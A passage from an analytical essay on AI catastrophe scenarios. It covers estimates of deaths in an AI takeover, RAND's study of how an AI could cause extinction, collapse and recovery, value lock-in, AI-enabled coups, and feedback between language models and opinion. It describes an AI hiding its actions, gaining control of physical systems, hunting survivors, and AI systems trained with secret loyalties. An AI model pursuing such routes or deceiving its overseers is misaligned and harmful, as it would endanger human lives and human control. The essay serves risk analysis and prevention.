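| Deaths in the other futures double to 70% | 22% | 77% |

Changing only *m* in Greenblatt's method could bring its result close to MIRI's conclusion. Expected deaths also depend a good deal on how many people die in futures with survivors, and so on how violent the takeover is. The other two inputs would have to change enormously to make a comparable difference.

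Greenblatt became somewhat less optimistic, raising his estimate of the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity, or does something about as bad to them, from roughly 25% to 35%. He put the chance of something effectively like extinction at 25%. He attributed much of the change in his estimate to uncertainty about what should count as extinction.

### Few deaths or nearly everyone

The writer John Clark Levin objects to the middle of Greenblatt's range. He expects a superintelligence to kill either relatively few people or practically all of them.

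One of Levin's reasons is that people would fight back. An AI that killed billions and spared the rest would have to care just enough about people to take power without killing them, but too little to mind its factories killing them. He doubts that people would watch the oceans boil without resisting. Either they would win early, or the AI would wipe them out to end the resistance.

He also argues that defences tend to hold until they break. Hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic low until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. His third argument is an analogy with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Of those that kill anyone, about half kill everyone on board, and only a few kill something like 35% or 50% of the passengers. Finally, he thinks an AI might not weigh tradeoffs as rationally as Greenblatt's calculation requires.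 When today's systems defy people, he says, they have often slipped into a deluded or malicious persona, and a superintelligence in that state might kill people even if it lost a great deal by doing so.

The point about resistance is the strongest, because Greenblatt's estimate largely leaves out what people do while the machines expand. The air crash comparison is much weaker. Everyone on an aeroplane is in one place, whereas people are spread over a planet and are hard to reach, so a disaster could stop short of extinction in many ways. Levin's argument from irrationality also supports the opposite conclusion, since an irrational AI might as easily fail to finish killing everyone.

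Levin's main figures are not conditional on a takeover. They cover every way in which superintelligence might turn out:

- a 29% chance that everyone dies, or that only a tiny fraction of people survive in zoo-like conditions
- an 8% chance that it kills more than 1% but less than 99% of people
- a 63% chance that it kills less than 1%.

Levin's 29% and Greenblatt's 25% aren't directly comparable. Greenblatt assumes a takeover has already happened, whereas Levin puts most of his probability on futures with few deaths, many of which involve no takeover. Levin's 29% also includes futures with a few survivors, so it isn't an estimate of strict extinction.

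For the case in which a takeover does happen, Levin gives expected deaths of around 89%, against Greenblatt's 50%. He doesn't show how he got there, but the number follows if takeovers make up exactly the first two groups and about half of humanity dies on average in the second:

(29 + 8 × 0.5) / 37 ≈ 0.89.

If so, he left out any takeover that kills less than 1% of people. Greenblatt's definition includes bloodless takeovers, so some of the gap between 89% and 50% may come from their different definitions of a takeover.

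### Whether the difference matters for what to do

Greenblatt thinks people should rarely act differently depending on whether a takeover would kill 25% of people on average or 90%, or whether it would lead to extinction 10% of the time or 90%. Any survivors would still have lost control, and the long-term future would probably be much worse. Christiano and Levin broadly agree. Soares says he hasn't thought about the question in great depth because he cares most about what happens to the wider universe.

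The decision whether to try to prevent an AI takeover need not depend on whether it would kill everyone. If the chance of a takeover were 10%, a figure invented for illustration, and one would kill an average of 25% of the eight billion people alive, the expected deaths would be 200 million. With an average of 90%, they would be 720 million. Either number would justify an enormous effort, even for somebody who cares nothing about distant galaxies.

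Whether an AI takeover would kill most people matters for some decisions. A patient who might be cured by advanced AI, and who cares mainly about people alive today, could reasonably accept a higher risk of takeover if a takeover would probably leave most people alive. The size of the risk of death also matters when informing the public. A commenter told Soares that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the universe, and that warning them of near-certain death would be deceptive if the real chance were much lower. The commenter compared this to climate activists claiming that a missed emissions target would soon kill everyone on Earth. Soares rejected the charge, saying that he does expect what he would call death.

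The estimate also affects which precautions are worth taking. Greenblatt notes that some measures would not stop an AI takeover in the long run but could reduce the number of people killed in earlier failed attempts. These measures could save hundreds of millions of lives if most people would survive a takeover, but they would only delay deaths a little if it would eventually kill everyone.

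## The view that AI could wreck civilisation but leave survivors

A disaster caused by AI could destroy governments, industry and most of the food supply and kill billions of people without ending the species. People who find this more plausible than extinction usually doubt that an AI could reach everyone, whatever its goals.

According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed almost everyone in every environment where people live and left any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to understand and respond to the threat in time.

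### The last fraction of a per cent

About 8.3 billion people are alive today. If a disaster killed 99.99% of them, 830,000 would remain, roughly the population of San Francisco. If it killed 99.9999%, there would still be 8,300. The second disaster would kill about 820,000 more people than the first, a tiny number compared with the billions killed in either, but those people would be among the hardest to reach.

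Most people depend on the same networks of trade, transport and power, so one failure can harm hundreds of millions at once. The last survivors would be people whom the disaster missed because of where or how they lived, such as islanders, herders and the staff of polar research stations. People can also act to protect themselves. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, American Samoa kept infected ships out of its harbours and recorded no deaths from the disease, while nearby Western Samoa let a ship from Auckland dock and lost about a fifth of its population.

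In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Luisa Rodriguez (2020) puts the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. This is the smallest group with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth. A smaller group would suffer more inherited disease but wouldn't necessarily die out. Rodriguez notes that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Their numbers grew rapidly despite higher rates of several inherited diseases.

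Rodriguez's main argument is that survivors would live in many separate groups, and humanity would go extinct only if every group died out. If each group has a probability *q* of dying out, and the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all *n* groups die out is *qⁿ*. The table applies her method to today's population, assuming that survivors live in groups of 1,000 and, very pessimistically, that each group has a 99% chance of dying out.

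| Share of people killed | Survivors | Groups of 1,000 | Chance that every group dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 83 million | 83,000 | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 8.3 million | 8,300 | Practically zero |
| 99.99% | 830,000 | 830 | 0.02% |
| 99.999% | 83,000 | 83 | 43% |
| 99.9999% | 8,300 | 8 | 92% |

Under these assumptions, extinction becomes more likely than not if fewer than about 69,000 people survive. Rodriguez's own best guess, based on the obstacles survivors would face, puts the threshold between 8,000 and 80,000.

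The weak point of this estimate is its assumption that the groups' fates are independent. Rodriguez warns that her calculations underestimate the risk if they are linked. With a hypothetical 5% chance that a single cause wipes out every group on Earth, the chance of extinction with 830 groups rises from 0.02% to about 5%, and adding thousands more groups would hardly lower it. A drought in one region and a contaminated well in another are close to independent, but a changed climate would affect every group, as would an AI that searched for survivors.

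### What the RAND team found

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND investigated whether an AI could get past these obstacles. Vermeer describes the project in a Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the sceptical hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed.

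To test it, they tried to prove themselves wrong. They took three dangers that people commonly regard as existential and worked out how an AI might exploit each. A collapse of society didn't count, however terrible, because they were interested only in the death of every human. They also left aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone, and asked only whether it could succeed. They reached a different conclusion for each danger:

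- **Nuclear war:** probably not an extinction threat. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people and some usable farmland would probably escape.
- **Pandemics:** a plausible extinction threat. The main limitation is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find another way to reach them.
- **Climate change:** not an extinction threat if an AI merely sped up ordinary global warming, since people could move as far as the poles. Deliberate heating on a far greater scale could leave nowhere habitable, but an AI would have to organise a vast industrial effort and evade international monitoring.

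Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard, though not impossible, for AI to kill everyone. Critics of the extinction warnings can fairly cite this difficulty, but Vermeer's team expected to find no credible route to extinction and found two that it couldn't dismiss. Vermeer also discusses the dangers one at a time, though one could make another worse. A society that had just lost its hospitals and harvests in a war would be poorly placed to withstand a pandemic.

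The team identified four things that an AI would need:

1. an objective of causing extinction
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough to succeed
4. the ability to keep going without humans to support it, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had started to collapse.

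Vermeer says the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of these. He thinks someone could plausibly create an AI that had all four, perhaps without meaning to. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the team thought AI unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own at present. It could still cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make the decisions.

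The first requirement is the most open to dispute. Vermeer says none of the RAND team's scenarios could happen by accident, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to die as a side effect of an AI's industrial expansion. Such an AI would need to control physical systems and be able to run them without people, but it wouldn't need extinction as a goal. The RAND team studied deliberate attacks, so its results don't show whether such expansion would kill everyone.

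Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* challenges the third requirement, arguing that an AI that had already taken control would not need to hurry and could have billions of years to carry out its plan. This is a good reply for the period after a takeover, when there may be no government left to hide from. It doesn't apply to an AI that still has to defeat functioning states, which is when secrecy matters most. Vermeer's constraints are therefore a better guide to whether an AI could kill everyone in a single attack than to what it could do after taking control.

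### A collapse without a decisive moment

The RAND scenarios all involve a deliberate campaign. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that civilisation could also collapse without one. Her *accumulative* hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some further event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She contrasts this with the *decisive* hypothesis, that an existential catastrophe would come as an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence.

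The smaller disruptions are harms that people usually treat as problems of ethics or social policy. Kasirzadeh lists manipulation, misinformation, cyberattacks, leaks of private data, discrimination, mass surveillance, and job losses from automation. None of them threatens the species by itself, but she argues that they interact. For example, misinformation reduces trust in governments, which makes it harder for them to manage mass unemployment or the aftermath of a cyberattack. A fairly modest event could then bring the system down.

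To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a society can absorb any shock smaller than 10. Each year, harms from AI reduce that limit by 0.5, while repairs and reforms restore 0.3. After 25 years, the limit has fallen to 5. A shock of 6, which the society would once have survived, now causes a collapse. Someone who investigated only the final shock would miss most of the cause. If repairs and reforms had restored 0.5 a year, the limit would have stayed at 10 and the society would have survived the shock.

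The hypothesis therefore depends on the harms outpacing the repairs, and this is its least settled part. Societies do repair themselves, as when banks had to hold more capital after the financial crisis of 2008. Kasirzadeh suggests that historical precedent, expert judgement and continuous monitoring could help to set the critical thresholds, but she leaves evaluating them to other work. Until someone does that, it will be difficult to show that any particular harm from AI is not a step towards collapse.

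Sienicki and Sienicki point out that repairs might fall behind if essential institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure, because they may all fail together. A small example, unrelated to AI, occurred in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals and banks. Most services were running again within days because technicians could go from machine to machine and repair them. They had electricity, transport and working telephones, which they might not have in a wider collapse.

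Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is easy to confuse with gradual disempowerment, because both unfold slowly and neither requires a superintelligence. In gradual disempowerment, institutions may keep working very well but stop serving people, which could leave a rich world in which humans have no say. In Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, institutions stop working, though people could still be free to govern themselves after the collapse.

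Kasirzadeh thinks her hypothesis can bring together two groups of researchers who often treat each other as rivals. She cites a 2023 CNN interview in which Geoffrey Hinton said his concerns "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, who is known for her work on discrimination by AI systems. He didn't consider her concerns "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, some of the harms that worry Gebru could be early stages of an existential catastrophe, which would be another reason to reduce them.

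However, her definition also requires the collapse to be unrecoverable. A gradual loss of resilience explains only why a society would fall, not whether it could recover. The evidence on recovery comes from research on other disasters, and most of that research has nothing to do with AI.

### How many people would be left

The economist Robin Hanson (2008), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, compares social collapse to a fall down a staircase. The first slip drops a person only one step, but it can lead to a second slip and then a long fall. Similarly, a disaster might do more damage by breaking up the cooperation people depend on than it does directly.

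In *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated how smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would cool the climate, how much this would reduce harvests and fish catches, and how many people each country could then feed. They found that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, most of them through hunger and many in countries that no bomb had hit. More than a billion people would still survive in the model.

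Rodriguez considers three cases, one of them far worse than that famine. Her figures start from a world population of 8 billion.

| Initial catastrophe | Survivors of it | How many she expects to survive what follows | Her verdict on extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills 50%, with little other damage | 4 billion | Most likely tens of millions, if civilisation collapses | Exceedingly unlikely |
| Kills 90%, with ruined infrastructure and severe cooling | 800 million | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
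| Kills 99.99%, with ruined infrastructure and severe cooling | 800,000 | Probably tens of thousands after a few decades | Fairly unlikely |

In the first case, Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere, since the four billion survivors would probably keep essential services running in some regions. If it did, she expects their number to fall to between 10 million and 100 million, so the aftermath would kill almost as many people as the catastrophe itself. Leftover supplies would feed billions of people for only several months to a year, and she expects armed groups to fight over them until the remaining food could support those still alive.

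The same supplies would last a smaller population much longer. Rodriguez estimates that 800,000 people could in theory live on them for decades, although much of the food would spoil before they could eat it. She calls this time the "grace period", because survivors could use it to learn to farm, fish and hunt.

Survivors would need to learn how to survive. The Franklin expedition left more than 100 explorers stranded in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for millennia. The explorers slowly died because they didn't know how to hunt there. Rodriguez replies that one to two billion people are subsistence farmers who already know how to grow their own food. Other survivors would have books, knives, matches and plastic sheeting. She checked a popular survival handbook and found almost all the knowledge that would have saved several lost expeditions.

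Cold and radiation would also affect some places much less than others. In models of a nuclear winter, the Northern Hemisphere cools the most, so farming might continue in Australia, New Zealand and parts of South America and Africa.

These estimates are careful guesses. Rodriguez reports spending between less than an hour and about ten hours on each question, and she describes several of her calculations as very rough. She is most worried that she has underestimated later shocks, or that frightened groups would avoid one another for a generation and stay too small to reproduce safely. Her conclusions extend only about one generation, so they don't cover what would happen to the survivors' descendants.

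### Whether survivors could rebuild

A small population could grow back quickly. If 8,300 people increased by 1% a year, they would number 8.3 billion after about 1,400 years. At 0.1% a year, it would take nearly 14,000 years.

The forum post *Irrecoverable collapse* warns against taking growth for granted, citing two essays, one by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears and the other by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, which argue that the rapid growth of the past few centuries was not automatic. Geruso and Spears add that technological progress depends on population, since fewer people make fewer discoveries. A small population might then remain small and poor. But birth rates are low today in societies with cities, schools and contraception, and it is hard to know what they would be among farmers after a collapse.

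Survivors would have some advantages over their ancestors. They could take steel from ruined buildings instead of smelting ore, and study an engine instead of inventing one. They would also know that electricity, vaccines and aeroplanes are possible.

This knowledge might not last. *Irrecoverable collapse* describes experiments that store data in quartz glass, diamond and dehydrated DNA, but says researchers have paid very little attention to whether a society without advanced technology could read and understand such an archive centuries later. A printed manual on making fertiliser or repairing a water pump might be more useful than a perfect record that requires a laser to read.

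Fuel is a more serious problem. The first industrial societies burned coal that lay close to the surface, and people have since used up much of it. Extracting the rest often takes heavy machinery, which survivors could not build without fuel. Charcoal might replace some of the coal, as it still does in some of Brazil's iron production, but growing enough wood takes a great deal of land. Scarce fuel could delay a second industrial revolution by centuries without making it impossible.

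The longer recovery took, the more likely it would be that a natural disaster killed all the survivors. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, which suggests a natural extinction risk of very roughly 1 in 3,000 per century. Over a recovery lasting 10,000 years, the risk would be about 3%. Rodriguez notes that natural disasters killed less than 0.2% of the world's population even in 1931, their deadliest year in the last century. The risk would be higher if all the survivors lived in one small region, where a single drought or epidemic could affect them all.

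Haydn Belfield (2023), in *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk*, thinks a collapse would probably not cause extinction or be permanent, though he doesn't rule out either. He thinks it matters more which political and ethical systems would dominate the world that emerged. Survivors might rebuild factories and power stations under a government much worse than most of today's.

On the whole, the evidence suggests that civilisation would recover from a single, temporary disaster. But that evidence comes from wars, plagues and famines, which cannot detect rebuilding and act to stop it, as an AI might.

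### When the machines still need people

An AI that wrecked the world economy could also destroy what it needs to keep running. Data centres need electricity, cooling, spare parts and technicians, and their backup generators usually have fuel for days rather than months. New chips come from a few factories that depend on specialised machines and very pure materials from many countries. Rodriguez defines a civilisational collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems for more than six months. Large data centres would not keep running through such a collapse, though a few computers with solar panels might.

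Dependence on people therefore limits what an AI could do after a collapse. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, the AI systems that had helped weaken society would probably fail along with it, and survivors would face hunger and disease but no intelligent opponent. The research on recovery applies fairly well to that case.

This protection has two gaps. Some kinds of damage, such as an epidemic or a changed climate, would continue after the machines had stopped. And a capable AI that understood its dependence on human upkeep would have a good reason to keep the economy running, and people alive, until robots could do the maintenance. In that case, human upkeep would only delay a disaster, although the delay would give people time to notice what was happening.

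To operate without people, an AI would need machines that could mine and refine materials, generate power, make chips and repair one another. Nobody has built an industrial system that can do all this without human help. If someone did, a collapse would no longer disable the AI, and the survivors' prospects would be much worse than in Rodriguez's cases.

Such an AI could prevent a recovery without killing anyone, by occupying the best land and mines or by destroying every new power station. People might then live as farmers or foragers for thousands of years, which would be an unrecoverable collapse rather than an extinction.

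If it did pursue them, it could take its time. Imagine that 830 groups survive and that the AI has only a 1% chance each year of finding and destroying any particular group. The chance that a given group lasts 1,000 years is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

and the chance that at least one of the 830 does so is only about 3.5%. The calculation assumes that groups never split to form new ones. If they multiplied faster than the AI found them, people could survive indefinitely, much as rats do in cities. But the AI could also search harder, and it would have no deadline.

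Until AI can maintain itself, which is Vermeer's fourth requirement, the dispersal of the human population strongly protects against extinction. After that, dispersal mainly gives people more time, and whether anyone survives depends on the AI's goals.

### Preparing for a collapse

Prevention would still come first, since even a recoverable collapse could kill billions of people. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting chemicals that heat the planet and improving pandemic surveillance. These measures would help whether the danger came from an AI, a government or an accident. He also supports investment in AI safety research but opposes shutting down AI development, because he thinks people value its benefits highly and shouldn't give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. Someone who thought that catastrophe more likely could accept all his findings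 about survival and still disagree with him about a shutdown.

A commenter on *Irrecoverable collapse* ranks the options that remain if prevention fails. The best is containing the disaster, followed by keeping civilisation going despite it, planning to rebuild after a collapse, building refuges in case everyone else dies, and finally leaving archives from which someone might restart civilisation. This order makes sense because the earlier measures protect billions of people, whereas a refuge protects perhaps a few hundred. Hanson still thought refuges worth considering, because about a hundred people might be enough to continue the species, even if they had to start again as hunter-gatherers.

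Larger food reserves would give survivors more time to recover. Power and water companies could keep equipment that staff can operate by hand, and practise using it. Hospitals, banks and governments could avoid relying on the same AI model, so that one fault would not stop them all. These precautions look wasteful in an ordinary year, so governments would probably have to require them.

Food reserves and refuges would do little against an AI that could maintain itself and acted to stop people from rebuilding. Protection has to come earlier, while the machines still need human workers. Governments could require that power stations, mines and chip factories depend on people to run, and that those people be able to shut them down. This would be expensive, and it would become harder to justify each year that the machines worked without trouble.

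## The view that the main danger is a future that cannot be changed

An AI that stopped the survivors of a collapse from ever rebuilding would keep them in a bad state indefinitely. Some researchers consider such permanence the main danger of advanced AI, and think it could happen without a collapse or any deaths. Civilisation could keep its cities and laboratories, and grow richer, while its rulers or values became impossible to replace.

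Ord calls such a world an unrecoverable dystopia. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic entry *Dystopia*, he distinguishes three kinds by how many of the people living there want it:

- *Enforced dystopias* suit some people, who impose them on the rest. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the best-known fictional case, and North Korea is arguably a real one on a local scale.
- *Undesired dystopias* suit nobody. The writer Scott Alexander imagined a society in which everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the system, but none of them dares to be the first to stop.
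- *Desired dystopias* suit most of the people who choose them, such as a society that willingly replaces itself with machines that cannot feel.

As with Bostrom's flawed realisation, whether a world counts as a dystopia depends partly on one's ethics. A classical utilitarian, who judges a world by its total happiness, might call it a dystopia even if everyone lived as well as today's most privileged people, if a far happier world was permanently out of reach. Few people would call that a catastrophe, so the case for worrying about lock-in is easier to make with futures that their inhabitants would want to leave.

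### What the proponents claim

The philosopher William MacAskill brought the idea to a wide audience in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He uses *value lock-in* to mean that the values guiding those in power stop changing. In passages quoted in Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he argued that events this century may well decide whether authoritarian or egalitarian values govern the future. He reasoned that people can copy software exactly, so it can outlive any machine it runs on, and an AGI could therefore keep the same goals indefinitely.

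That October, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argued in *AGI and lock-in* that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed description of almost any set of values, and to build institutions that competently pursued those values for at least millions of years and plausibly trillions. Their argument leaves open whether anybody would do this.

Writers define lock-in in several ways. According to *What is lock-in*, Riedel's earlier definition required a *singleton* (a world with one decision-maker at the top) run by an AGI whose values don't change. Under the broader definition in *AGI and lock-in*, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if people could reasonably be very unsure of its long-run outcome before that time and much less unsure afterwards.

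MacAskill explains the advantage of this wording in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. A ruling council might be free to change its policy at any time but never do so. A definition that required escape to be impossible would exclude that council, although it is just the sort of case people worry about. The drawback of the broader wording is that it does not clearly distinguish lock-in from other lasting effects of history. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* also includes lasting changes that are too small to count as existential catastrophes.

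### How AI could remove the causes of change

MacAskill thinks technology could remove reasons that past rulers and systems fell, such as the death of the ruler. Francisco Franco groomed Juan Carlos for years as his successor, but after Franco died in 1975, the new king helped turn Spain into a democracy. An AGI trained to hold a ruler's goals would not age. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training a close imitation of himself, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies.

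Revolts have often succeeded because soldiers stopped obeying. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides, and Nicolae Ceaușescu lost power within days. Automated forces could remove the possibility of soldiers disobeying, and a government might eventually have no revolt to fear. MacAskill expects most beings created after AGI to be artificial, with preferences chosen by their makers, and thinks parents or states might be able to choose children's preferences too. A dictator whose subjects were made to approve of him would not need to watch them. A democracy could also shape its citizens' preferences, with good intentions. If moral progress depends on each generation forming its own views, it could stop once parents could make their children agree with them.

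Outside rivals ended other regimes. The Khmer Rouge killed or purged its opponents in Cambodia but ruled for less than four years before Vietnam invaded. A world government would have no neighbours to invade it. Even several powers could freeze the arrangements between them, if they could check each other's military AI and signed a treaty that AI systems enforced. Defence might also become so much easier than attack that everybody kept what they already had. MacAskill thinks defence could have this advantage between stars, in which case the first groups to claim other star systems might hold them indefinitely.

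Values also drift under the same rulers and the same laws. In 1896 the US Supreme Court accepted racial segregation, and in 1954 it struck down segregated schools under the same constitutional amendment. MacAskill, following Finnveden and colleagues, describes how a dominant power could prevent such reinterpretation:

1. It trains an AGI to understand a constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
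2. It makes every military and police AI obey the constitution and accept the AGI's ruling in disputes.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places.
4. Whenever later versions learn something new, it reloads the original to check that their goals haven't shifted.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever Americans disagree about their constitution.

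The stored copies can also correct one another's errors. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of damage every year, and the system repairs all the copies once a year to match the majority. The original content survives as long as most copies are undamaged at each repair.

| Copies | Chance in a year that most are damaged | Chance within a million years | Chance within a trillion years |
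|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically certain | Practically certain |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | Practically certain | Practically certain |
| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion | 0.04% | Practically certain |
| 21 | 1 in 31 quadrillion | Practically zero | 0.003% |

A few more copies therefore protect against random damage for vastly longer, but they give no such protection against a flaw that all the copies share or an attacker who can reach them all.

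A regime doesn't need all this equipment on its first day. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for 10 years and uses them to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. If the risk were 10% in each period, however long, the regime would have a 35% chance of surviving the first ten periods, or 10,230 years, and that chance would keep shrinking towards zero. If the risk started at 10% but halved with each period, the chance of surviving all ten would be about 81%, and it would hardly fall after that.

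### Lock-in by AI systems and lock-in by people

Misaligned AI systems that took over could use the same methods to preserve their own goals, and so could people whose AI obeyed them perfectly. Progress in alignment makes a takeover by AI less likely, but it could also help a dictator who wants an AGI to guard a constitution for a million years, because the dictator first needs to know how to give an AGI a goal that it will keep.

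*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, might use AI to take control of a country. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, but plotters with AI systems that could do those jobs would no longer need it. Davidson and his colleagues are most concerned about heads of state, military leaders and the people who run AI companies, and they identify three weaknesses that such people could exploit.

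The most visible is open loyalty. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that answer to him personally. Another is secret loyalty, in which somebody inside an AI company trains a system to look law-abiding while serving one person's interests. If that system then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and a country might equip its army with machines loyal to that person. The last is exclusive access. The leaders of a company far ahead of its competitors could keep its best systems to themselves and use them for planning, persuasion and cyberattacks.

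The argument depends on AI being able to replace people in most of these roles, and no army or civil service is close to that today. A successful coup would not by itself lock in the new rulers' power, since many coup governments have lasted only a few years. They would still have to make their position steadily safer, as in MacAskill's example, but they would already have removed the people most likely to stop them.

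A coup of this kind might also end with the AI in charge. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power, and could hardly use other people to control those systems. Misaligned systems could then very easily take power themselves. If the systems instead handed power to the plotters, that would be at least some evidence that alignment was working.

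Economic change may also lead to a future that cannot be changed. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers a small but serious chance that AGI concentrates the world economy so much that democratic institutions break. He also thinks AI could bring abundance and more freedom than people have ever had. Gradual disempowerment could likewise become permanent without anyone planning it.

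### Feedback between language models and opinion

Beliefs might also become entrenched without anyone planning it. Language models learn from what people write, and people then learn from the models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) used a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations to investigate whether this loop could entrench false beliefs in a whole population.

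In the mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate the same unknown number. At every step, each person makes an imprecise measurement and also hears the AI's estimate, which combines everybody's. The people treat the AI as an independent source. But part of what they hear is their own earlier opinion coming back to them, so they count the same evidence twice, and the AI then learns from their inflated confidence. If the AI gives each person's view a weight of *λ*₁ and each person gives the AI's view a weight of *λ*₂, one trip round the loop multiplies the weight of an old opinion by

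(*N* − 1) *λ*₁ *λ*₂.

If the result is below 1, the echoes fade and everyone eventually reaches the right answer, but if it is above 1, the echoes grow. At 1.1, an initial opinion has about 14,000 times its original weight after 100 trips, while each new measurement still counts only once. The group becomes more and more confident in an answer that is almost certainly wrong. With 100 people and one AI, weights only slightly above 0.1 are enough to cause this. A chatbot can have hundreds of millions of users, but Qiu and colleagues note that people usually give each opinion less weight as the group gets larger. They also note that people check facts and that AI systems can learn from sources other than human opinion.

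For the simulation, the researchers used 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to play people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an expert, whose opinion was only a summary of the group's. The simulated people consulted this expert repeatedly, and on all four topics their opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. For example, the average opinion about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg rose from near 0.5 to around 0.9 over 200 rounds. The convergence isn't surprising, because the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the expert and gave them no new evidence. The move to an extreme is more interesting, but it could be a tendency of the language model that real people don't share.

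The real conversations came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 chats that 167,062 people had with OpenAI models through a third-party website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in people's messages and measured how varied they were, focusing on the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion. If the loop narrows people's ideas, variety should fall over time, and fall faster once a model trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

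Variety fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three model updates the researchers could test, though one of these results depended on which measure they used. Among the most active 1% of users, after controlling for who was writing, the updates were associated with less variety on all six measures, but only two of those effects were statistically significant.

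This is far from permanent lock-in. People may type less varied things to a chatbot without having changed their beliefs, and a year of data can't show whether the variety would come back. People who notice their opinions narrowing can also still find other views in books or from friends. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they don't yet know why the drops occurred. They want experiments that randomly assign people to different chatbots, which AI companies are best placed to run. For now, the study is a reason to keep measuring the variety in what people type.

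### Whether anything could last that long

No institution has kept its values fixed for thousands of years. The Catholic Church has lasted for nearly two thousand, but in 1965 it endorsed a right to religious freedom that popes had condemned in the 19th century. MacAskill answers in the Forethought essay that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball still ends up in a slot. The comparison shows that a long period of change can end, but not that this one will. Friction stops a wheel, and history has no equivalent unless AI removes the deaths, revolts, rivals and drift that have kept values changing.

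Hanson doubts that immortality would make values stable. Companies, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change. People change their minds during a single lifetime. Software can last for ever in principle, but in practice it "consistently rots".

Exact copying answers some of this, because organisations change partly as people join and leave. The point about software is harder to answer. An old program with unchanged code usually stops working because the computers around it have changed, and an AGI that enforced a constitution could have a similar problem. Suppose the constitution protects "persons", and 500 years later somebody makes a thousand copies of one mind. The original AGI, when reloaded, may never have considered whether these are a thousand persons, and either answer would take society in a new direction. MacAskill can accept a good deal of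 drift, since the definition he favours allows a society to keep changing within a much narrower range than before. But accepting more drift makes it harder to say what has been locked in.

Hanson also doubts that a single power would take over. He thinks only one scenario in MacAskill's book comes close to achieving this, in which a single AI very quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity, and he considers that unlikely. In 2025 MacAskill replied, in effect, that a country or alliance could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one if AI progress sped up further AI progress. This still assumes explosive growth, so it won't convince people who share Hanson's doubts. Hanson also argues that aliens would arrive to compete in roughly a billion years, but this matters less, because a regime that lasted only a million years would still last about three times as long as *Homo sapiens*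 has existed.

Nobody can observe that a regime is permanent, because one that has stood for a thousand years might fall next year. The subjects in Greaves's example couldn't tell that their dictatorship was secure. *Here Are The Pathways* avoids part of this difficulty by counting anything that stays stable for centuries or longer as lock-in. Researchers can also study the conditions that would make lock-in possible, such as whether an AI's goals survive further training, or whether a government's security forces could operate without human staff. But no available evidence could distinguish a regime that will last 500 years from one that will last a million, so the claim about trillions of years will continue to rest on engineering arguments. People who want to prevent lock-in don't need that claim, because the prospect of 500 years of tyranny is enough reason to prevent it.

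### Lasting commitments that people might want

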